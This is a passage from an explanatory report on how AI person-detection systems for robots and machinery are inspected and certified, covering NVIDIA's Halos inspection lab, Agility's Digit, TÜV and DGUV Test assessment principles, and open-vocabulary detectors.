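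An inspection body examines an item against requirements and reports what it found at that time. A certification body decides whether a product conforms to a standard, lets the maker use its mark and usually keeps checking afterwards, as exida does with its surveillance audit. NVIDIA states that final certification by an outside agency is a separate assessment, but it labels products that pass its lab's review "Halos Certified", which buyers could easily mistake for that outside certification.

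Besides hardware, the reviewers' scope includes AI safety and the "safety of intended functionality", the subject of the car standard ISO 21448. They can therefore ask a manufacturer for evidence about missed detections. But NVIDIA describes a review of designs and documents, and doesn't mention trials with people in front of a sensor, of the kind BG BAU has done.

NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab works under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. ANAB, the American board that accredits such bodies, had accredited the lab by June 2025, when it extended the accreditation to cover IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 for uses such as factory automation and mobile robots (ANAB, 2025). On 22 June 2026, ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) described the lab as ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of "physical AI", meaning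 AI that acts through machines.

Accreditation does not require the lab to be independent of NVIDIA. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 distinguishes three types of inspection body:

- Type A has no part in designing, making, supplying or using the items it inspects.
- Type B inspects only for the organisation it belongs to.
- Type C may belong to a company that designs or supplies such items and may inspect for outside customers, but the company must keep inspection apart from its other work, and nobody may inspect an item they designed.

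NVIDIA's lab inspects other companies' products that contain NVIDIA computers, so the lab best fits Type C. ANSI says the lab meets the requirements for competence and impartiality, but its announcement does not name the lab's type.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the outcome because only products that use Halos components can go through the programme. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees the programme as part of NVIDIA's growing influence over companies that build robots. Accreditation guards against reviewers approving a customer's design without proper scrutiny, but is less effective against problems missed by both the lab and the engineers who wrote the manuals the lab checks against.

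GGBA's *CertX and SGS join NVIDIA's robotics safety program* (2026) lists six certifiers that recognise NVIDIA's lab as part of their own process: CertX, SGS, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions and exida. CertX, which belongs to the Swiss testing company SGS, has recognised the lab's reports since July 2025. SGS (2026) says it can use them, where applicable, as inputs to a broader assessment. If a certifier accepts the lab's finding on the detector without re-examining the evidence, only the supplier's own staff have examined that part.

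### Plans for Agility's Digit

Agility, an American company whose humanoid robot, Digit, works in warehouses and factories, is the first robot maker to use the Halos system for robotics. According to NVIDIA's account in Tech Briefs, Agility is integrating an NVIDIA computer and NVIDIA safety software into a system it is building to detect people near the robot. The two companies then intend to have the lab examine Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against standards including IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, before a third party certifies the robot.

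The account doesn't give a target performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL), operating conditions, certifier or date. It also lists TR 5469 among the standards to meet, which is odd because that document only offers guidance. An inspector can check whether Agility followed the guidance, but that alone would not give the detector a PL.

Because a humanoid falls without power, an assessor would also have to examine the software that keeps Digit balanced when it stops for somebody.

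Another part of the Halos system is more similar to the packing cell. In NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, cameras mounted around the work area feed AI agents that adjust how a robot behaves. Tech Briefs lists safety applications built this way as part of Halos but gives no performance level for them.

### Simulated factories and certified processes

On 21 October 2026, TÜV SÜD and the consulting firm Accenture presented a concept called the Physical AI Safety Suite, according to *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The suite uses NVIDIA technology to build a digital copy of a factory or warehouse. Simulations and AI agents then assess the layout, the operation of the robot fleet and the safety of each robot's task. TÜV SÜD remains responsible for the independent assessment and certification. It expects that plants using the suite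 could start production up to 30% sooner.

A simulation can show whether two robots will block an escape route, because engineers know the dimensions and speeds involved. It is less reliable for testing person detection. Agarwal and colleagues' rendered building-site scenes suggest that an assessor could approve or reject the same detector depending on which computer-generated human figures the software used.

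In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI safety. It covers the management processes of the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese car maker. The certificate shows that the centre has a defined way of handling requirements and data, but it does not establish how often any of the centre's detectors misses a pedestrian.

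### What the assessors advise

The German accident insurers set out the most detailed position in the ten principles of DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). The first is to prefer conventional technology wherever it can do the task. Under others, an AI assistance system "cannot be rated as a safety function" and AI-based systems are no substitute for classical protective devices. The tenth requires the manufacturer to keep collecting information after the sale. For person detection, the reason is that people look so varied that even a thorough analysis can miss exceptional situations.

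DGUV Test says the first principle reflects the state of the art and that the insurers must adapt or even drop it as technology advances. DGUV Test also allows a control system to make safety decisions with the help of AI if the data, hardware and software meet certain conditions. The document dates from April 2021, before zero-shot detectors were in wide use.

A more recent article in the insurers' magazine gives much the same practical advice. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, Beckers (2025) writes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI is safe. He accepts that these systems are fundamentally deterministic, but says a proof is difficult because they are sensitive to tiny changes and not every scenario can be tested. For now, he recommends using AI as an assistance function under GS-BAU-70, and he expects a proof to become more likely as research and standards progress.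 In the same issue (DGUV Forum, 2025), the insurers' chief executive, Stefan Hussy, writes that testing AI for machine guarding still needs a lot of research and development.

Invanta announced its SIL 1 certificate in the same year, which does not necessarily contradict Beckers. SIL 1 is the lowest level, and an assessor may accept a well-argued case that Beckers would not call rigorous. Or the certificate may not cover detection performance, which Beckers considers unprovable by classical methods. Publishing the certificate and its conditions would settle whether the two conflict.

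TÜV AUSTRIA is more optimistic than the German insurers. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) presented a catalogue for auditing AI in safety-critical uses, developed with the Johannes Kepler University Linz and two other partners. It covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) states that companies can already obtain independent certification. A machine builder who passed such an audit would have useful evidence about the model, but would still have to establish a performance level under ISO 13849-1.

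The search found no published position from UL Solutions on learned detectors in machine safety functions, only its recognition of NVIDIA's lab. exida has published doubts about whether the methods proposed for AI are suitable, but no test principle comparable to GS-BAU-71.

### Open-vocabulary models

The search also found no certificate or inspection report for an open-vocabulary model. One may exist, because the search did not cover every certifier's register and manufacturers can keep certificates private. LUIS says it trains its models in its own lab, on its own data, for commercial vehicles and mobile machines. It can therefore show an assessor its training data, which the builder of the packing cell cannot do.

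The builder could still have the zero-shot detector assessed as a class C assistance system, while the rated sensor provides the required protection. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026), the current edition of GS-BAU-70, covers stationary machines and requires no PL or SIL for this class. Under it, the manufacturer must also control who can change the configuration, which would include the prompt, the label list and the threshold. Because GS-BAU-71 applies only to mobile machines, the testing body would have to design its own detection trials for the cell, which could include the worker bent double over a pallet.
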